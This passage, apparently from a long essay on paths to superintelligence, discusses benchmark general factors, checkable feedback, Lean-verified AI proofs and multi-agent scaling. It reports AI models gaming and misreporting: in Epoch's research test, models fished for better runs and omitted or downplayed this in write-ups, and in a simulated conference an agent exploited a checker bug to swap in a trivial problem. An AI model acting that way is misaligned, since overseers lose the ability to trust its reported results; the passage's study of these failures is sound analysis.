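Researchers have applied the same method to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, or standard set of test problems, as a test. Ilić and Gignac did this in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Later analyses include Krakauer's, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

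| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation from the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, without the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but most are above the human range. An earlier paper by Burnell and others, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning and the basic skill of predicting text. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which should cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such tests for people.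 Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming exercises and graduate science. A general factor in those scores is very weak evidence about whether a model can, for instance, run a project for six months.

Some of the correlation, but not most of it, arises because newer models are better at everything. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, and Krakauer found that release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark. Removing that trend left an average correlation of 0.71, which by the formula above gives a general factor of 77%.

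However, models released in the same month also differ in size and cost, and removing the time trend does not remove those differences. Most developers train on much the same web text, which covers law, cookery and calculus, and a larger model learns more of all of it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that in the study with three factors, comprehension had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. Similarly, a developer with twice the budget can buy more mathematics problems and more programming exercises, and its model will improve at both, even if practice at one does nothing for the other.

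Epoch AI describes these possibilities as two worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve performance on all of them at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found that the next-largest pattern separated models that were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but worse at vision and very hard mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. The five models that scored highest on this measure were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so it was called "Claudiness". Anthropic had focused on making Claude good at programming and agentic work, and its advanced mathematics had improved less. This suggests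 that skill spread less freely than it would in the deep world. The pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence.

A better test would check whether models still rank in the usual order on an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. Outsiders can't easily run such a test because they don't know what the models saw in training. For now, "general achievement", the term Ilić and Gignac suggest instead of "general intelligence", seems a fair description of what the benchmarks measure.

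Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for those from the following six months, and then to 64% once models appeared that reason at length before answering. But these groups contained eight, seven and four models, and four is far too few to establish a trend. Scores were also approaching 100%. When every model answers nearly everything correctly, the remaining differences are largely chance, which lowers the correlations even if the models' abilities haven't changed.

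AI abilities could be uneven compared with human abilities even if a single general factor fully explained the differences between models, because that factor describes only how models rank against each other. Suppose three successive models score 90, 95 and 99 on one task and 10, 20 and 30 on another, while the best human scores 80 on both. The models' scores on the two tasks rise together, with a correlation above 0.99. Yet all three models are superhuman at the first task and far below human level at the second.

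### How uneven current models are

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 to define AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. As Krakauer explains, they based the definition on a psychological theory that divides human cognition into broad abilities. They chose ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Those scores date from October 2025, and developers have since replaced both models. A system could also score 90% and still be unable to remember anything it learned yesterday, and the total would not reveal that gap, which matters most for claim (3).

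The AI researcher François Chollet has long argued that developers can make a system skilled at a benchmark by giving it enough training data. He created the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of these tests, and 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived.

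The software company MindStudio points out that Astra took the ARC-AGI-3 test with an adapter that the older models on OpenAI's chart didn't have, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The adapter doesn't undermine the score itself, since finished products often use similar help. MindStudio also reports that the ARC Prize team, which runs the test, called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

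The same model did much worse on longer practical work. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and MindStudio reports a score of about 57.9% on Terminal Bench 4.0, which involves long command-line tasks. Astra has room to improve, but these scores don't show how it compares with people, who might also find the tests hard.

Overall scores can hide this kind of unevenness. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is useful for comparing models released years apart. But two models with the same index could differ greatly at a particular job if, for example, one were better at programming and the other at mathematics. An employer choosing between them would learn more from trying both on its own work than from comparing their index scores.

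### Whether the weakest abilities are catching up

An uneven system can still be better than people at everything if its weakest ability is above human level. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel say, an AI's strengths will probably differ from ours because it is designed differently, but that doesn't determine how high its weakest ability can rise. The blind spots in Go programs show that a program can play very well and still have a weakness, and that developers can reduce a weakness without removing it.

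When a system will surpass people everywhere depends on its slowest ability, and averages can mislead here. If a system is behind people by $H(t) - S(t)$ at a task and gains $g(t)$ points a year, it needs

$$T = \max_t \frac{H(t) - S(t)}{g(t)}$$

years to catch up at every task, assuming steady progress. An ability that is 30 points behind and gains 10 a year takes three years. One that is only 10 points behind but gains 1 a year takes ten. The ability that looks weakest today may therefore not be the one that holds a system back longest.

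Many weak abilities have improved quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 (released in March 2023) at 0 out of 10 for both solving new problems on the spot and visual processing, and GPT-5 (released in August 2025) at 7 and 4. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by about 34 points a year on competition mathematics, where early models did badly, and by 9 points a year on general knowledge, where they had less room to improve. Astra failed about a third fewer Terminal Bench tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about a fifth fewer OSWorld tasks.

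Long-term memory is the clearest exception. Its score stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and Genewein and colleagues still listed continual learning as a weakness in 2026. Developers can partly work around this by letting a model keep notes, but a model that has to reread its notes each session hasn't learned a job the way an experienced colleague has.

Benchmark results may also overstate how evenly abilities rise. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, and developers then work on those weaknesses. Abilities that nobody measures could be improving much more slowly. In what Epoch AI calls the contingent world, where abilities rise together only because developers work on each of them, developers would have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark. Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle stops them from covering every kind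 of task this way, but progress would last only as long as the investment did.

Some weaknesses may be especially hard to train away because the work is hard to mark in large quantities. A developer can mark a million mathematics answers automatically, but it takes an expert to notice that a report has missed its most important finding. A model that would have missed the same finding can't do the marking in the expert's place.

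## Why abilities grow faster where answers can be checked

A Go program can play millions of games, and each one ends in a clear win or loss. A hospital manager who writes a ten-year plan gets one try and may never learn whether another plan would have worked better. Many people who doubt that more computation will lead to superintelligence argue that machines became superhuman at games because games offer unlimited practice with an exact score, while most valuable work offers neither.

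Their objection concerns checkable feedback, an easily obtained and reliable automatic signal of whether an answer or action was right. A broadly superhuman system would still be possible without it, so claim (3) could still be true. But its absence could easily make claim (4) false, because present methods depend heavily on such signals. Mathematics has become the main test of the objection since 2025. A computer can check a mathematical result, even though mathematics isn't a game and often requires new ideas.

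### Training on answers that a computer can check

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. OpenAI reveals little about its methods, but it rewarded its GPT-5.6 models for written reasoning that led to successful output, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* (2026). A common version of this training has four steps.

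1. The developer collects problems that a program can mark, such as equations with a known solution or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, say 16.
3. The program gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training makes each attempt more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem:

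$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25. The right ones get $A_i = 0.75$ and the wrong ones get −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the right ones. Nobody has to show the model a solution. As in AlphaZero's training, the method doesn't refer to how well people do.

If all 16 attempts fail, however, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing. *Test-Time Self-Distillation* makes the same point about pass-or-fail rewards in general: a system can't learn from them until it has found a solution. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has only a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. Self-play largely avoids this problem, because two equal copies of a Go program each win about half their games, whether both are beginners or both are champions. The difficulty of a fixed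 set of mathematics problems doesn't change as the model improves, so developers have to keep finding ones that the model solves some of the time.

A single score also gives little information about a long attempt. If a 400-line proof fails because of line 212, training discourages the other 399 lines too. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes a method called SDPO that uses written feedback as well as the score. For example, a model's program might crash with an error message about reading from an empty list. The model then re-evaluates its attempt with that message included in its input, and gives a lower probability to the words that caused the crash. Training moves the model's ordinary predictions towards these better-informed ones. Because both sets of predictions come from the same model, the method doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher.

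### When the score is only a proxy

A program can pass a test on five lists either because it can sort any list or because it has stored the five answers. The developer wants the first kind of program, but the tests are only a proxy for that, and reinforcement learning based on them rewards both kinds equally.

This problem gets worse as tasks get harder. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. On a problem that the model solves half the time, 1,000 attempts produce 500 right answers and about 10 wrong ones that pass, so 98% of the rewards go to right answers. On a problem that it solves 1% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 10 right answers and about 20 wrong ones that pass. Two thirds of the rewards then go to wrong answers, and training makes those mistakes more common. A checker can therefore help a model improve up to some level and then start to hold it back.

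In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue formally that imperfect rewards limit how far a model can improve itself. They also think the shortage of training data is really a shortage of outside confirmation that text is true, which a model can't supply however much text it generates. They suggest getting that confirmation from commerce, where a payment clears or a shipment arrives. The proposal suits their employer, Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces, but it is a fair answer to the claim that only games and mathematics have checkable results.

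Commercial tasks still give much less informative feedback than games do. A confirmed delivery doesn't show whether buying the goods was wise. Long tasks also fail often, and the causes are hard to trace. In Ding and Wang's example, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) has to find a supplier, compare prices, ask about changes to the product, negotiate, pay and confirm delivery. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole purchase works only $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ of the time, and an agent that learns only the final result can't tell which step went wrong.

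### The mathematics of 2025 and 2026

Mathematics has unusually good ways to check answers, and AI has improved at it extremely fast. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98%.

Benchmark problems have known answers, but checking new research requires checking the argument itself. Mathematicians can now do this with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in full detail. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. When a step fails, Lean reports where it failed and what remains to be proved, which gives an agent more to work with than a single pass-or-fail score. The agent can then repair that line and try again. Because Lean checks every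 step, many agents can also divide up a long proof without having to trust each other's work.

In September 2026 OpenAI published its proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Human work may also have contributed to it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a stronger result that needs no outside force, which they proved with a great deal of help from AI.

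Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. A shortcut lets computers find the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

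### How Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that infinitely many zeros of a certain function, the points where its value is zero, all lie on one line. It implies very precise estimates of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove it and failed, but made progress on a related problem. Anthropic reports that mathematicians could previously show that at least 41.6% of these zeros were on the line, and that Claude raised this to 67.2%. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and gave much of the checking to 60 copies of itself. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, the people in charge did little more than encourage it, telling it, for example, to "believe in itself".

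The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for any of those approaches to settle the hypothesis itself. Three months later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a full proof that used a different approach. It was 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge credited both Claude and human guidance. According to Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and steered Claude to the right place to try something similar for the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Among other things, Claude suggested how to imitate a step in an older proof by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov that had seemed to have no counterpart for whole numbers.

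Alpöge, an expert, spent months on this work with Claude and chose its direction. People also supplied most of the mathematics that Claude built on. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Smaller results often needed much less human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta's reporting that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, though none was as large as this one.

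Nobody could check 17 million lines by reading them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the four things that volunteers established within a day:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
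- The theorem that it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Only the first of these depends on human judgement, and it concerns a short definition rather than the huge proof. Relying on a translation can still cause problems. Torres reports an argument by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. If so, the theorem is still proved, but someone who studies the written proof isn't studying the argument that the computer checked.

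The checkers could also contain mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but still built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound. That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

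Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. The choice of problem makes this more convincing. For decades, people had said that proving the hypothesis would be a sign of very advanced AI, whereas a sceptic could say that the famous problems AI systems solved earlier just happened to suit them. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and shortly before it appeared they expected one around 2035.

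Mathematics thus shows that machines can excel at more than games, but it supports the sceptics' explanation of why they excel. The word "definitely" also sets a high standard. Very few kinds of work have anything like a proof checker, which gives an answer in minutes or hours, costs little and almost never accepts a mistake.

### A research task with a score

Checkable feedback isn't always enough for AI systems to do well at a research task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a scored Epoch AI test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, did not do well. They had to invent a new way to train language models that would beat a strong existing method. The human result for comparison was SDPO, which neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip developers use to train AI, but not the internet.

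On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time it achieved only 15%, apparently by reusing older methods that Sol knew. Fable 5 achieved 2% (full report, Owen 2026), which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above average, even if the method does nothing. The models' own notes show that they understood this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the network), but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all.

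The score was measurable, so missing feedback can't be the whole explanation. But measuring it took a lot of computation, and the results were noisy. If one experiment took 50 hours of processor time, a model could run only 60, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. Still, a good researcher can learn a lot from 60 experiments.

Newer models had probably read about SDPO in training but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. Claude Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several experiments went badly. These models already knew an idea that worked, so at least part of their difficulty must have been carrying it out and judging when to persist.

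The timing of feedback also matters. Reinforcement learning on mathematics changes a model's parameters over many problems before anyone uses the model. In Epoch's test, the parameters of Sol and Fable 5 stayed fixed, so the models had to learn from their results by thinking about them. Training a model specifically to invent training methods would be expensive. If one attempt costs $5,000, then 100,000 practice attempts would cost $500 million.

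Models can be surprisingly bad at learning from scores in this way. Epoch AI had several models play Earthborne Rangers, a card game, up to 30 times each. It gave them the rules and a list of the cards, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Their scores hardly improved, and all stayed far below an expert human's 20 out of 21 points. The models dated from around the middle of 2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so later ones may do better.

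A poor test result may also partly reflect how the testers connected the model to the task. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on public ARC puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software around it stopped discarding its private reasoning after every move.

AI has done much better on some other research tasks with a score. The AI company Prime Intellect asked models to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 needed 2,726, which closed $564/690 \approx 82\%$ of the gap. None of the models invented a fundamentally new method, and the best results combined techniques similar to known ones. That may explain why Fable 5 did so well here and so badly in Epoch's test. A score helps a model choose among the ideas it already has and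 adjust them, but if none of those ideas is good, the score can only show that they don't work.

Agents have also done badly at research without an agreed score. MINT Research describes CRUX, a Princeton project in which agents worked on research questions and the people who originally studied those questions judged the papers. The agents managed the engineering, but the judges rejected their papers.

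### Whether imitation stops at human level

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that has learned to imitate human writing. For work that nobody can check automatically, the model's ability may come mostly from that imitation. A model that copied one person would level off at human skill, but language models need not, because they learn from millions of people who make different mistakes.

Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

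$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single judge. With 25 such judges, it would be right more than 98% of the time.

A language model can take this kind of vote through the way it chooses its words. It gives each possible answer a probability $p_i$, and a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, changes those probabilities to

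$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose 70% of players make a good move in some chess position and 30% make a bad one. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates them perfectly blunders 30% of the time. At a temperature of ½, the formula squares both probabilities, so the good move's share becomes $0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) \approx 84\%$. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that the model plays the good move approaches 100%.

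Voting only removes mistakes that people don't share. If each of the three judges is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the question is misleading, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. And if all three learned the same error from the same textbook, adding more judges who learned from it doesn't help.

In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that a network can sometimes play chess better than the players it imitates. They trained networks to imitate games by weak players, then had the networks choose moves at a low temperature. A network trained only on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500. But a network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't clearly surpass them, which the researchers linked to a lack of variety in its training games. All of these networks were far weaker than a master.

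*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu et al., 2025), a follow-up, describes two more ways a model can exceed its sources. It can rely on different experts for different questions, as a person asks a plumber about pipes and a lawyer about contracts. It can also combine facts that no single source had together. For example, one paper might report that a dye sticks to a certain protein, and another that the protein builds up in a diseased organ. A model that has learned from both could suggest using the dye to detect the disease.

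Predicting a text can also require more skill than writing it. Yudkowsky (2023) gives the example of a scientific paper's results section in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. The scientists only had to report what happened, but a model that predicted their results perfectly would have to work out how the experiment would turn out. Similarly, writing "8,633 = 89 × 97" is easy after multiplying 89 by 97, but predicting the factors from 8,633 is much harder. Training on human text can therefore set a target above human skill. Models may not reach that target, and in practice they get many such lines wrong.

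In areas with good ways to check answers, developers then made imitation less important by using it as a starting point and training on results, as with the chess model QUEEN. No model could have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had written one.

### The abstraction barrier

A model that exceeds every writer it learned from might still depend on their concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier and credit the idea to their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. On this view, current models are very good at combining concepts that people have already put into words, but can't form basic new ones from raw observations. Their superhuman performance would then come only from speed and memory.

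Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it limited to the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could arrive at general relativity without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That seems right, but the example may not show a weakness peculiar to machines. No person of that time could have done it either, and it took people more than two centuries, with telescopes and laboratories. A fairer test would let the model make observations and run experiments, and give it much more time. The example does show that reading alone may not be enough, however intelligent the reader is.

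Lerchner's underlying claim, which is stronger and more disputable, is that computation can't discover basic new concepts without a being that has experiences and can connect symbols to physical reality. AlphaZero is hard to reconcile with this view because it rediscovered human chess openings without seeing a human game. Lerchner could reply that the rules of a game already supply its concepts, and that a system learning about the physical world isn't given such rules.

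It is hard to say how original the Riemann proof is. It relies on a huge amount of existing theory, as one would expect from a model that recombines human ideas, but Alpöge describes a use of that theory that no mathematician had thought of. Number theorists will be better able to judge once someone produces a readable version, since written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. But even if the proof contains no new concept, it solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. If there is an abstraction barrier, a system can apparently go well beyond the best humans at some tasks before reaching it.

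Genewein and colleagues suggest that getting past the barrier may require systems that learn by interacting with the world instead of mainly from text. Their progress would then depend on how fast experiments can be run, as the plant breeder's depends on how fast wheat grows. This is a serious problem for forecasts of very rapid improvement. It doesn't undermine the claim that machines can exceed people, because people have to wait for the same experiments.

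### The evaluation problem

Work beyond human level is also hard to evaluate. Developers need feedback that is plentiful, covers general ability and still works when no person could have produced the answer. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. They consider it unsolved and think it could seriously slow progress. Benchmarks already stop being useful quickly, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath lasted about 14 months.

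Strong systems also find flaws in whatever grades their work. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, though some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. Comparing the proved theorem with the original statement, as the volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis, would presumably catch this trick, but a grader of business plans has no original statement to compare with.

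One proposal is to let AI systems test each other. In a contest with a winner and a loser, nobody needs to know the best answer, and the opponents get better as the system does. Another is to have one system set problems for a second to solve. The setter needn't be more able than the solver if it can work backwards from an answer. For instance, it can multiply two large prime numbers and ask the solver to find them from the product. But this works only for problems that can be built from their answers, and designing a good foreign policy isn't one of them. KataGo's blind spots also show that a system can beat copies of itself for years and still have a serious weakness.

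Developers could instead set an open-ended goal, such as making scientific discoveries. Progress toward it would measure something people actually want and would be hard to make without general ability. But Genewein and colleagues point out that feedback on such goals is rare and noisy, so a system would learn slowly from it.

People can also keep grading the work themselves, with help from AI. A reviewer who can't judge a 300-page engineering report may be able to check it one calculation at a time if an AI system breaks it into small enough claims. Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, which Genewein and colleagues mention, builds on this idea by splitting hard tasks into parts that weaker systems can handle, then using the combined result to train a stronger system. Its success depends on whether completing the parts correctly is enough to complete the whole task correctly. For example,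 every calculation in a report on a proposed bridge could be right even if the bridge's location is wrong.

### Whether skills from checkable tasks spread

Developers wouldn't need to grade every kind of work if training on mathematics and programming also made models better at everything else. A model that has learned to check its steps and abandon a failing approach might do the same when writing a legal argument.

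In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried the gains over to other areas. They then trained versions of one model on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning produced skills that carried over well, whereas training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it lose other abilities. The way developers train models on checkable problems may therefore matter as much as the problems themselves.

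*Denser ≠ Better* reports that SDPO, the method from Epoch's test, can speed up learning in the area a model trains on but doesn't prevent the model from forgetting other things, and that the model's performance can collapse on unfamiliar material. More detailed feedback may teach a model one task so thoroughly that the skill becomes narrower.

Results on ordinary work suggest that abilities do spread beyond tasks with checkable answers, but only partly. General models have beaten champion debaters at persuasion, which has no automatic check, though some of that skill presumably comes from the human writing they learned from. Yet in November 2026, in the same week that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any of the tasks taken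 from its own work.

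## Reaching superintelligence by combining many systems

A company can design an airliner even though none of its engineers could do it alone. Some researchers think AI could become superintelligent in a similar way, through many systems working together. Claim (3) allows this. It requires one system that beats people at virtually every task that has headroom, but that system can have any number of parts. If this works, AI as a whole could go much further even if individual models level off near human ability, perhaps because of an abstraction barrier.

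### A collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) describes superintelligence as a large collection of AI services, each doing a particular kind of job, such as translating documents. Together, the services could do almost anything people want done, at a superintelligent level, even though no single system could do it all. Drexler objects to the usual picture of superintelligence as a single mind that pursues goals.

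A fixed collection of services would fail at any job that nobody had built a service for. Drexler answers that building a service is also a job, so the collection can include services that develop new ones. If a hospital wanted to read a new kind of scan, the development services would collect examples, train a system and test it. Drexler therefore separates learning from competence, since one AI system can do the training for work that another performs, whereas a surgeon has to learn an operation before performing it.

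This is a good reason to think that broad ability doesn't need a single mind. But it leaves most of the difficulty to the development services, which would have to work out what an unfamiliar job requires, find something to train on and judge the result. DeepMind's staff did all of this when they moved AlphaZero from chess to shogi. A development service could probably produce a system that reads scans, because later diagnoses show which readings were right, but it would have much more trouble producing one for foreign policy. Training also takes time, so a new service might arrive too late for an urgent job.

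### A general model with specialist tools

A general language model can start on an unfamiliar job at once, and developers can connect it to narrow systems for the parts it does badly. The developer gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. Genewein and colleagues expect an AGI to use this method to call simulators and programs that run code, for steps that need superhuman precision.

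A model doesn't need a tool's skill to use it, but it does have to identify when the tool would help, give it the right input and interpret the output. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, plays chess well below grandmaster level. If it sent every position to the chess engine Stockfish and played the engine's move, it would beat any unaided person, and it could still discuss the game afterwards.

Large projects are harder to cover with tools. Suppose good tools exist for 90% of the kinds of work people do, and a project involves 20 kinds chosen at random. The chance that tools cover all of them is $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$. In the other 88% of projects, the model must do some of the work itself, and a mistake in that part could ruin the rest. The gaps are also unlikely to be random. For example, no engine can determine which research question deserves the next ten years of work. Developers find it easiest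 to build superhuman tools for tasks with checkable answers, which are often the tasks that general models already do best.

### Billions of copies

Developers could also run a very large number of copies of one system about as capable as a person. Each copy has all the original's skills from the start, so computing power is the main limit on how many they can run.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows tenfold each year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of $10^{10}$ in ten years. Developers could then run ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. This assumes that the trends of the past decade continue for another, that all the extra computing power goes into running copies, and that each copy does the same work as today's. Genewein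 and colleagues note that more advanced systems may need much more computation, and that developers may use a large share of the computing power for research or for generating training data.

Their more cautious estimate leaves out the growth in spending. Better hardware and algorithms alone would still cut the cost of running a given system by a factor of at least four each year, or about a million over ten years ($4^{10} \approx 1{,}050{,}000$). Work that takes a billion dollars' worth of computing today would then cost a little under $1,000.

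In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the number of AI systems developers could run grows 25-fold a year. They multiply a 2.5-fold increase in the hardware for running models by a tenfold improvement in efficiency. Their evidence for the efficiency figure includes a fall in the price of a million tokens (short pieces of text) from $20 to about 4 cents in less than three years, for a model at least as good as GPT-3.5. Prices can also fall because companies compete harder, so the price drop may overstate the improvement in efficiency.

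Starting from a million copies, the number would pass eight billion after about 2.8 years at 25-fold annual growth, 3.9 years at tenfold and 6.5 years at fourfold. The choice among these rates matters much less than whether any of them can continue for that long.

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to see how millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than today's, could fall short of superintelligence. Whether they would depends on what each copy can do. The paper defines AGI by the median human but requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts, and a crowd of average people can't always replace one expert. In 1999 Kasparov won an online chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move, even though strong young players advised them. The comparison understates AGI a little, since AGI would probably be superhuman at many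 tasks from the start. But at tasks where each copy was only average, adding copies might not be enough.

### Steps that have to wait

Extra workers can't speed up a job whose steps have to happen one after another. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about computers with many processors in 1967. If a share $s$ of a job has to be done in sequence and $N$ workers can divide the rest evenly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

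$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{N}}$$

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 days, and 10 of those days have to be done in sequence, so that $s = 0.1$. Ten workers finish in 19 days, about 5.3 times as fast. A hundred workers finish in 10.9 days, and a million still need just over 10, so adding workers can never make this job more than ten times as fast.

Real jobs usually have a more complicated structure. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when agents have finished the steps it depends on. A coordinator adds agents as steps become ready. If the longest chain of dependent steps has 40 steps that take an hour each, the task takes at least 40 hours, however many agents are available.

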